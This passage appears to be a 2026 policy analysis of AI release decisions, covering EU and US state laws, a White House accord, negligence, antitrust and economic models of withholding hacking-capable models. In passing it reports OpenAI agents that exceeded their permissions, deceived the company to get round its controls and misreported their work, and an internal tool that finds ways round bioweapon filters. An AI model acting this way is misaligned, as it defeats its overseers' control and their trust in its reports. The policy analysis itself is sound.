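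Developers can improve at measuring capability without revealing anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic says it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had published the goal and the deadline in February, so outsiders could hold the company to them, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

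Containment is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors, and says that stronger isolation has caused great cost and delay. In August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to save money on containment because customers never see it.

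Reversing harm is the hardest requirement to meet for open-weight models, and a strict reading would rule out every open release. A more reasonable reading would require developers who publish weights to show much stronger evidence of the other abilities, especially measurement.

Security and containment are the hardest areas for outsiders to check, and they are also where companies failed most visibly in 2026. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent people who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Before a test began, an embedded evaluator could check whether the test machine was connected to the internet.

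## Release duties in law and in the White House accord of 2026

Companies admit embedded evaluators by choice, and until 2025 nearly every other precaution around a release was voluntary too. By December 2026, legal duties were in force in the European Union and California, New York's were weeks from taking effect, and six American companies had signed a nonbinding accord with the White House.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
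|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | The same developers as in California | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Duties before release | Test the model, reduce its risks and secure its weights | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | The same, and file a statement with the state | Internal controls and outside audits, not tied to any release |
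| Can it forbid a release? | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or recall a model | Not directly | Only for missing paperwork | No |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | The Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
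| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |

None of the four requires a developer to wait for official approval. The US government used export controls, not a law written for AI, to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call training compute a coarse measure of capability that drifts as methods become more efficient. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the models as an attacker would, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious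 incidents. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

These duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice with one accepted way to meet them. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Under the safety chapter, a developer:

1. writes a framework that states how much risk it will accept;
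2. examines each model for at least four dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
3. compares the estimated risk with its limits, leaving a margin for error;
4. goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable;
5. sends the AI Office a report with its reasons, normally before release.

Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

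The fourth step is the closest thing in force to a duty not to release. Its weakness is that the developer sets the limit. But the Commission can test a model itself and can demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission gained these enforcement powers under the Act on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. A company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, which is enough to affect a decision to launch a product.

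### California

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer therefore breaks the law if it releases a kind of model that its framework rules out releasing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the state ways to check their claims.

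The company can still change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also has a new reason to make vague commitments, which are hard to violate. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

The definition of catastrophic risk contains a version of the marginal-risk argument. It covers a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It excludes information already available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. A developer can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by showing that another company's model gives the same advice, so developers can't use each release to justify the next.

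Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Incident reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But the law defines a critical incident narrowly. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. One could argue that they had, but a company could honestly conclude otherwise. Even so, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena on 30 September as part of a formal investigation of the breach.

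SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The protection does not cover talking to journalists, which is how the staff worried about unreleased models made their views known.

No independent party has to check a company's report. An earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but California's governor vetoed it. Wiener expects such a requirement to return eventually, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois already has a law requiring independent audits, which takes effect at the start of 2027.

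AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is persuasive for test methods, which go out of date within months, but less so for who decides on a release, since a law could let an outside body object without prescribing any particular test.

### New York and the ban it dropped

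New York's legislature passed a stricter law in June 2025. The original text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation or to impose penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban would also have covered a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development and testing.

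Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* dates the final version to 27 March 2026. That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with disclosure rules similar to California's. It also removed the ban and the court orders and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

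Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* points out that the ban the legislature dropped never quantified how much risk was "unreasonable", so a developer could not have known in advance whether a launch was legal. Courts apply equally vague standards in other fields, but usually after an injury, when they have facts to examine. The legislature could have kept the ban and let a regulator define the limit. It chose to require information instead, and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, praised the result as the country's strongest AI "transparency law".

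The final text also defines an incident more narrowly, using California's definition. The original law covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording fits what OpenAI's agents did in May and July 2026 much better than the final text does.

New York remains stricter than California in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a large developer may not build, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new research centre at Binghamton University will help review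 the companies' frameworks. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is also considering a requirement for emergency shutdown mechanisms.

Both state laws could lose force if Congress passed a conflicting federal law. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the White House has proposed legislation to override such laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed the legislation as a proposal in July.

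### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and conduct during training and deployment;
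- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

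The companies and the White House agreed on a timetable on 3 December. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal teams, hiring the auditors and announcing a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

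On paper, the accord deals with the July breach more directly than either state law, because it covers training and specifically mentions models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. Its weak point is the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could hire a sympathetic firm, give it a narrow question and still meet the deadline. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but they apply common accounting standards and can face legal action for bad work.

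Other federal checks are voluntary too. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. The government kept the framework confidential, which makes it hard for developers elsewhere to adopt it as a norm. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president to publish it.

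### How negligence law would judge a release

A developer can also be liable under ordinary negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Both state laws leave this liability in place. Both legislatures also wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A lawyer could quote that statement, though it creates no new duty.

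American courts ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a developer $40 million and would lower the chance of a $5 billion cyberattack by 1 percentage point. The delay is worth $50 million in expected harm avoided, so a reasonable developer would wait. If attackers could do nearly as well with another model, the delay might lower the chance by only 0.2 points. It would then be worth $10 million, and releasing at once would not be negligent.

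Courts rarely have such figures for AI, so they would look at what other developers do. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they would have known about from radio forecasts. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug owners did not supply radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

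Voluntary norms can acquire legal weight. As more developers test for the worst case before publishing weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it becomes harder for a developer that didn't to explain why. The accord's audits could become a benchmark in the same way. Published guidance also counts. Barrett and colleagues recommend independent audits and staged release or structured access where appropriate, and quote the US standards agency NIST, which advises halting development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present until the developer can manage them. However, a company may avoid adopting or announcing an expensive precaution if it fears that courts will later hold it to that standard.

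A victim would also have to prove causation, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Unlike under SB 53, the developer could argue in its defence that the criminal might have used a rival's model instead. It would also blame the criminal. For such cases, New York's original law required that the release be a substantial factor in the harm and that the criminal's conduct be foreseeable and reasonably preventable. The final law provides only that developers may argue that somebody else was responsible.

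Negligence law can't reliably prevent the worst outcomes. Courts award compensation after the harm is done, and a developer whose model caused $50 billion of damage might be able to pay only a fraction of that. Negligence law is better suited to smaller, traceable harms, such as a break-in by a company's own AI agents during a test.

### Proposed bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) objects that the bill would reach systems already in use. The objection is serious because a list of precursors broad enough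 to stop a dangerous system early will probably also cover some harmless systems.

In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban also needs a careful definition, because a literal reading could cover the Darwin Gödel Machine and much of the ordinary research that Claude already does at Anthropic. Ziosi uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that fully automates AI research, which no company has achieved. A ban under that definition would not affect current work but might take effect too late to help. A workable law would need a threshold between the two definitions, and inspectors inside the companies, since a laboratory can automate its research without releasing anything.

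Opponents also argue that a ban would give up large benefits and let China take the lead. Supporters can answer that a ban would bind all American competitors at once, so careful developers would not lose out to careless ones at home, though they might still lose out to careless ones abroad.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to set a common rule among themselves risk breaking competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

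The accord's subscribers will need to do more than give similar speeches. US law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but it allows competitors to reach the same decision independently. OpenAI could therefore withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic could postpone a training run, without breaking that law. The legal risk grows if each company makes its restraint conditional on the other's, yet a company that fears losing a race wants assurance that its competitor will hold back too.

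A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. An engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public from dangerous work, but the US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Shared test methods and warnings about specific flaws are easier to defend, because they leave each company free to decide when to release. An agreement that nobody will release a model before a certain date, or train one above a certain size, looks much more like a restriction on supply. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop safety standards, but as a voluntary document it does not exempt them from antitrust law.

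Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, but it would give less protection to the "common limits" that Pachocki proposed. Those limits would be safer if they were set by law, because companies that follow a statute are not conspiring by doing so.

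### Models published abroad

All of these measures work best against a company that has offices, customers and money within a government's reach. The EU's law applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, and New York's applies to any frontier model operating in the state. But it is much harder to collect a fine from a laboratory with no local assets or to sue it for negligence. The accord binds only the six companies that signed it, and a ban passed by Congress would not stop training in China.

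Foreign open-weight models may also fall below the American thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active weight per token. With 104 billion active weights, Kimi K3 would cross the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and the American one after about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained the previous model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 may therefore count as a systemic risk under EU law but not as a frontier model under California or New York law, even though it ranks close to the best American models.

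Even a regulator with full authority over the developer cannot recall copies of published weights. Toh and Jain add that the tests behind an official report cover only the original model. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's large models for less than $200 of computing, and nobody has to assess the altered version before people use it. Toh and Jain would have public bodies decide who may obtain the most capable models, and would bar anyone from publishing their weights. That would work only if the countries that produce the strongest open models took part.

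Governments can more easily reach the companies that host these models, and most users of Kimi K3 depend on such companies. But California and New York place their duties on whoever trained the model, so a company that only hosts someone else's model has none.

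## When holding back helps: the cases compared

Developers still decide for themselves how long to hold back a dangerous capability, and they have no legal guidance on whether a delay will do any good. The table compares nine cases in which someone published, restricted or withheld such a capability.

| Case | What people feared | What was held back | For how long | Substitutes | Who got early access | What followed |
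|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers (2011–12) | A flu virus that spreads between people | Methods in two papers | Several months | Two teams had done similar work | Nobody | Journals published both, and US agencies began reviewing such work earlier |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news, spam, impersonation | The larger versions | 264 days for the largest | A student copy after six months | Four research institutions | OpenAI found little misuse |
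| Paraphrase Project (2023–25) | Toxic proteins that get past DNA screening | Details, data and code | About two years, and longer for some data | The design tools were already public | Screening and DNA companies | Better screening software |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Help with altering viruses | Viral genomes in the training data | Permanently | Viral data in public databases | Nobody | Researchers partly restored the missing ability |
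| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Harmful code | Nothing | No delay | Similar programs | Nobody | Other groups built on it |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Biological and cyber misuse | Only the versions retrained for harm | No delay | Three Chinese open models | Outside testers | Its part in later attacks is unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Hacking | The whole model | 63 days until a safeguarded public version | GPT-5.5, by June | About 50 organisations, then 200 | Fast repairs at large companies, slow ones in open source |
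| Kimi K3 (2026) | Hacking | The weights | 11 days | Stronger hosted models, weaker open ones | Users of the hosted service | More attacks using cheap open models, none traced to K3 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | The model exceeding its permissions and misreporting its work | The whole model | Never released | Irrelevant to the fault | Nobody outside | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later |

Longer delays did not reliably achieve more. The main DNA-screening tools had a first fix within about two weeks, while the 264-day delay in fully releasing GPT-2 ended without a reliable detector for its text. The results depended more on whether anyone could use the time to fix something and whether attackers could get the same capability elsewhere. Two papers from July 2026 model these conditions mathematically.

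### The economics of disclosure timing

Both papers build on the economic model behind disclosure deadlines, published in 2008 by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu. In the model, a planner chooses how long a flaw stays secret and a vendor chooses when to patch it. Without a deadline, the vendor can delay patching because customers bear much of the loss. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites 2010 research that supports part of this, finding that vendors patch faster once a flaw is public.

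Landolt and colleagues, however, describe a model by Canann in which disclosing flaws benefits society only if attackers could easily find them anyway and enough users install the patches. AI makes flaws easier to find, but it does not lead more users to install patches.

A release date for an AI model could also act as a deadline, giving every software maker the same reason to fix flaws quickly. Anthropic set no release date when it announced Mythos Preview, although its deadlines for individual flaws still applied. A partner that expected a long restriction could reasonably have put other work first.

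### Whom restriction delays

Commey divides the people who might use a withheld AI model into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are a large, scattered group of software maintainers and organisations, many of whom lack the money or contacts to find a substitute quickly.

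Each group finds substitutes at a rate of $\lambda$ per year by any route, including theft and rival releases. The chance that a group finds one within $t$ years is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, and its average wait is $1/\lambda$ years. Commey's baseline rates are $\lambda_S = 0.95$ for sophisticated attackers and $\lambda_D = 0.70$ for defenders, so attackers wait about 12.6 months on average and defenders about 17.

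To compare the two sides, Commey adds up the time each has the capability while the developer restricts it. Later years count for less, at a discount rate $\rho$ of 0.35 a year. A group that finds a substitute at time $T$ and keeps it has $e^{-\rho T}/\rho$ discounted years of access. Averaging over all possible values of $T$ gives

$$A = \int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda T}\,\frac{e^{-\rho T}}{\rho}\,dT = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda+\rho)}$$

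This quantity always rises with $\lambda$, so restriction gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. At the baseline rates, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90.

That alone does not justify release, which would give everyone the maximum of 2.86 discounted years. Sophisticated attackers would gain 0.77 years and defenders 0.95, but opportunistic attackers would gain nearly all 2.86 because they have almost no substitutes. Whether release is justified depends on how much harm the opportunistic attackers would do.

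Immediate release can also help attackers more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders need eight months. One year after an immediate release, it has added about 3.7 times as much expected capability to attackers as to defenders.

### When open release beats control

Commey then derives a threshold from a simpler version in which harm rises in proportion to attackers' access. Let $H$ be the total discounted harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the capability from the first day. Let $L$ be the net loss from open release if those attackers could never find a substitute. $L$ is the loss from extra misuse and from being unable to recall the weights, minus the benefits of release and the help it gives defenders.

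Under restriction, attackers still do a fraction $\lambda_S/(\lambda_S+\rho)$ of $H$, because they eventually find substitutes. The developer can't prevent that part by withholding the model. Writing $\theta$ for $L/H$, open release is better when this fraction exceeds $\theta$, which means

$$\lambda_S > \lambda_S^* = \rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

If $L$ is half of $H$, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better when attackers need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If $L$ is 80 per cent of $H$, the threshold rises to 1.4, and release is better only when they need less than about 8.6 months.

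Some decisions have no threshold. If $L$ is at least as large as $H$, perhaps because opportunistic attackers would do great damage, restriction is better no matter how fast sophisticated attackers are. Release is always better if it would be beneficial even without substitutes.

### Whether a head start works

A defender-first window works in Commey's sense if the selected defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

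$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the yearly rate at which selected defenders finish deploying protection, $\lambda$ is the attackers' substitution rate $\lambda_S$, $\tau$ is the length of the window in years, and $e$ is about 2.718. The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

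With $\mu=0.5$, $\lambda=4$ and $\tau=1$, the formula gives $0.111 \times 0.989$, or about 11 per cent. Extending the window indefinitely would add almost nothing, because attackers are eight times as fast. The table also includes Commey's baseline rates and some variations on them.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Window | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
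| 2 years ($\mu=0.5$) | 3 months ($\lambda=4$) | 1 year | 11% |
| 4.8 months ($\mu=2.5$) | 12.6 months ($\lambda=0.95$) | 1 year | 70% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1.72 years | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 63 days | 33% |
| 2 weeks ($\mu=26$) | 12.6 months | 63 days | 96% |
| 2 years ($\mu=0.5$) | 12.6 months | 63 days | 8% |

The last three rows use the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Claude Fable 5. In a window that short, the result depends almost entirely on how fast the defenders are. Extending the window to a year would barely help the fastest defenders but would raise the slowest group's chance from 8 to 26 per cent.

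Nobody has measured $\mu$ well. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average covers only completed patches, and most of the flaws were still unpatched. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws on 2 November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own count for the same date was 629 known patches, which is still small.

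*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) examined patches released after a flaw became public and found that developers were more likely to fix a flaw soon after disclosure than after a long wait. Commey's formula uses a single average rate, which assumes that a flaw unfixed for six months is as likely to be patched next week as a new one. If the older flaw is actually less likely to be patched, a longer window achieves less than the formula predicts unless somebody helps the slow projects. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

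Commey's baseline may assume attackers are slower than they are. AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If attackers' average wait were that short, $\lambda$ would be between 1.7 and 3, and with baseline defenders even an endless window would work only 45 to 59 per cent of the time. But as Commey points out, the lag between release dates differs from the time a particular criminal needs to get a model running. The lag also does not account for theft.

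VulnCheck's count is another clue to how quickly others catch up. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Many of the other finders were probably defenders, but attackers can rediscover flaws too. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence because the list leaves out the many flaws that were still secret.

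### How the assumptions change the preferred policy

Commey also built a fuller version of the model, in which a large gap in attackers' favour does disproportionately more harm, and used it to compare four policies. At the baseline values, a defender-first window scored best at −1.067, narrowly ahead of immediate open weights with safeguards (−1.112), followed by controlled access (−1.459) and open weights with few restrictions (−1.955). The best window lasted 1.72 years, but Commey had capped the length at two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation.

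Because these values are illustrative rather than measured, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges for each input. The table shows how often each policy performed best.

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Middle ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window or open weights with safeguards | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |
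| Open weights with few restrictions | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

An analyst who considers only moderate values would rarely recommend permanent control, while one who allows extreme values would recommend it about a third of the time. These figures are shares of the assumptions considered, not probabilities that a policy is right.

The amount of opportunistic misuse affected the results more than the speed of attackers' substitution did. In the middle ranges, control was best in 2.5 per cent of combinations in the quarter with the least misuse and 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. It was best in 25.3 per cent of combinations in the quarter with the slowest substitution by attackers and 12.9 per cent in the quarter with the fastest. A developer therefore needs to know how many new attackers a release would create, as well as whom a delay would hold up.

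### A game between a laboratory, attackers and defenders

Landolt and colleagues concentrate on software flaws and timing. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. The laboratory moves first and can release a new AI model to everyone, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers, or keep it from both.

Attackers and defenders then compete over one or more flaws for 48 weekly rounds. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker has to find the flaw and build an attack, or can reverse-engineer a shipped patch. Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the player's AI model. The damage the attacker does is the defender's loss, so working backwards from the last week gives each side's best strategy. The laboratory picks the delay that gives the best result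 for defenders after subtracting its own losses from waiting.

Their central finding is that defenders benefit from having a better AI model than attackers, and gain little when both sides improve together. The weekly chances they used for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, show why. Adding up the average wait at each step for a single flaw, and ignoring attacks built from patches, gives these times:

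| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's working attack | Defender's shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up defenders by three weeks but attackers by more than four. Giving it only to defenders puts them ahead, because only they speed up.

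In the full game with two flaws, a loss of 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on one completely unpatched flaw. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the defenders' result barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks became more frequent. The defenders' result improved to −9.47 when they had Mythos Preview and attackers stayed on Opus 4.6. The best delay was 24 weeks.

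### Estimates from language models

Nobody has measured the weekly chance that a particular AI model finds or fixes a flaw, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate it in five roles, including malware expert and compliance officer. Each role used the same benchmark results and system cards to estimate the chances for five AI models. The average estimate for building an attack in a given week rose from 14 per cent with Opus 4.6 to 26 per cent with Mythos Preview, while the estimate for testing a patch rose only from 29 to 37 per cent.

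The researchers then varied the estimates at random, according to how much the five roles disagreed. Giving defenders early access remained the best option in 80 to 95 per cent of trials, depending on which new model the laboratory was releasing. These trials give weaker support than five independent sets of estimates would, because all five roles were played by GPT-5.1 reading the same evidence. If GPT-5.1 overrates attackers, that error probably appears in all five roles' estimates.

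The conclusion also depends more on those estimates than the researchers suggest when they attribute it to the defender's longer list of steps. With their figures for GPT-4o, the same calculation puts the defender more than four weeks ahead despite the extra steps. The attacker takes the lead only with later models, for which the panel thought the chance of building an attack had risen sharply.

The figure of 168 days is even less certain. With one flaw instead of two, the best delay halves to 84 days, and the game handles at most three flaws, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands. The researchers also had no public data on the laboratory's cost of waiting, so they assumed a value from the range in which a limited delay is best. For Mythos Preview, some early access was best at every cost they tried, so the case for early access is stronger than the case for any particular length.

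### Shared shocks and private motives

A single event can give both attackers and defenders a substitute. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, everyone with enough hardware could use them from the same day. Commey assumes that the two sides find substitutes independently. Commey's formula also leaves out the possibility that attackers steal access from one of the defenders selected for a head start, which can speed up the attackers too.

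Commey also treats a substitute as either adequate or not, but Kimi K3 was adequate for some attacks and not for others. It could attack a weakly defended network, but it scored 32 per cent on the browser-attack test, far below the leading American models' average of 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Landolt and colleagues leave out substitutes. Attackers in their game stay one generation behind until the laboratory chooses otherwise, which was not true of anyone who could use GPT-5.5.

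In both analyses, the best policy is the one that most benefits society or defenders, but a real laboratory has other motives. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it improves security, so a company may restrict a model for too long. Another company may publish too early because free weights undercut a rival's product while other people bear the harm from misuse. The laboratory in the game counts every loss to defenders as its own, but Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real one may choose a shorter delay than society needs.

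Each analysis also has a single laboratory making the decision, so neither allows for the unilateralist's curse.

### Which cases the two analyses explain

Mythos Preview fits both analyses best, since the danger was hacking, defenders could repair software, and substitutes were on the way. Comparing Anthropic's 63 days with the game's 168 would still be misleading, because the public got a version whose classifiers blocked hacking, and the game doesn't include safeguards. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which came out 149 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first and paying users were to follow within days, while its strongest hacking abilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers. Commey's policies also apply to a whole AI model, so neither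 analysis can represent a developer that releases most of a model but withholds a single ability.

The Paraphrase Project fits the older economics of disclosure better because the team withheld knowledge of a flaw that a few companies could fix, rather than an AI model.

Commey's question explains more of the GPT-2 dispute than the game does, because readers can't be patched the way software can. Jeremy Howard complained that a hostile government could afford to copy the model while small groups of defenders could not, which is the case where $\lambda_S$ exceeds $\lambda_D$. OpenAI would reply that the delay held up spammers with little money. Both can be right, since they are talking about different groups. Withholding gpt-oss would have delayed few people of any kind, because comparable open models already existed. The same reasoning applies to AlphaEvolve, which outsiders closely matched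 on one showcase problem within a week.

Control works better in cases like the H5N1 papers, where few attackers could have found a substitute, the possible loss was enormous, and no software update could have protected people. These conditions raise Commey's threshold or remove it. The game is of little use here because its defenders win by shipping patches within weeks.

GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither analysis. Both assume that harm comes from attackers who use the AI model and that defenders are better off with it. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its own behavior, so releasing it to defenders first would have brought that problem into their networks. Commey's analysis includes a cost for failures under controlled access, which could in principle cover such damage, but the baseline sets it to zero. OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions, according to Digital Trends'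 *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, so cancelling this release did not settle whether to release those versions.

Both analyses assume that a released capability doesn't change after release, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-improving code becomes more capable as language models improve. Code that greatly sped up AI research would also help everyone who had it build substitutes for whatever a developer withheld next. The rates that Commey treats as fixed would then depend on what developers had already published.
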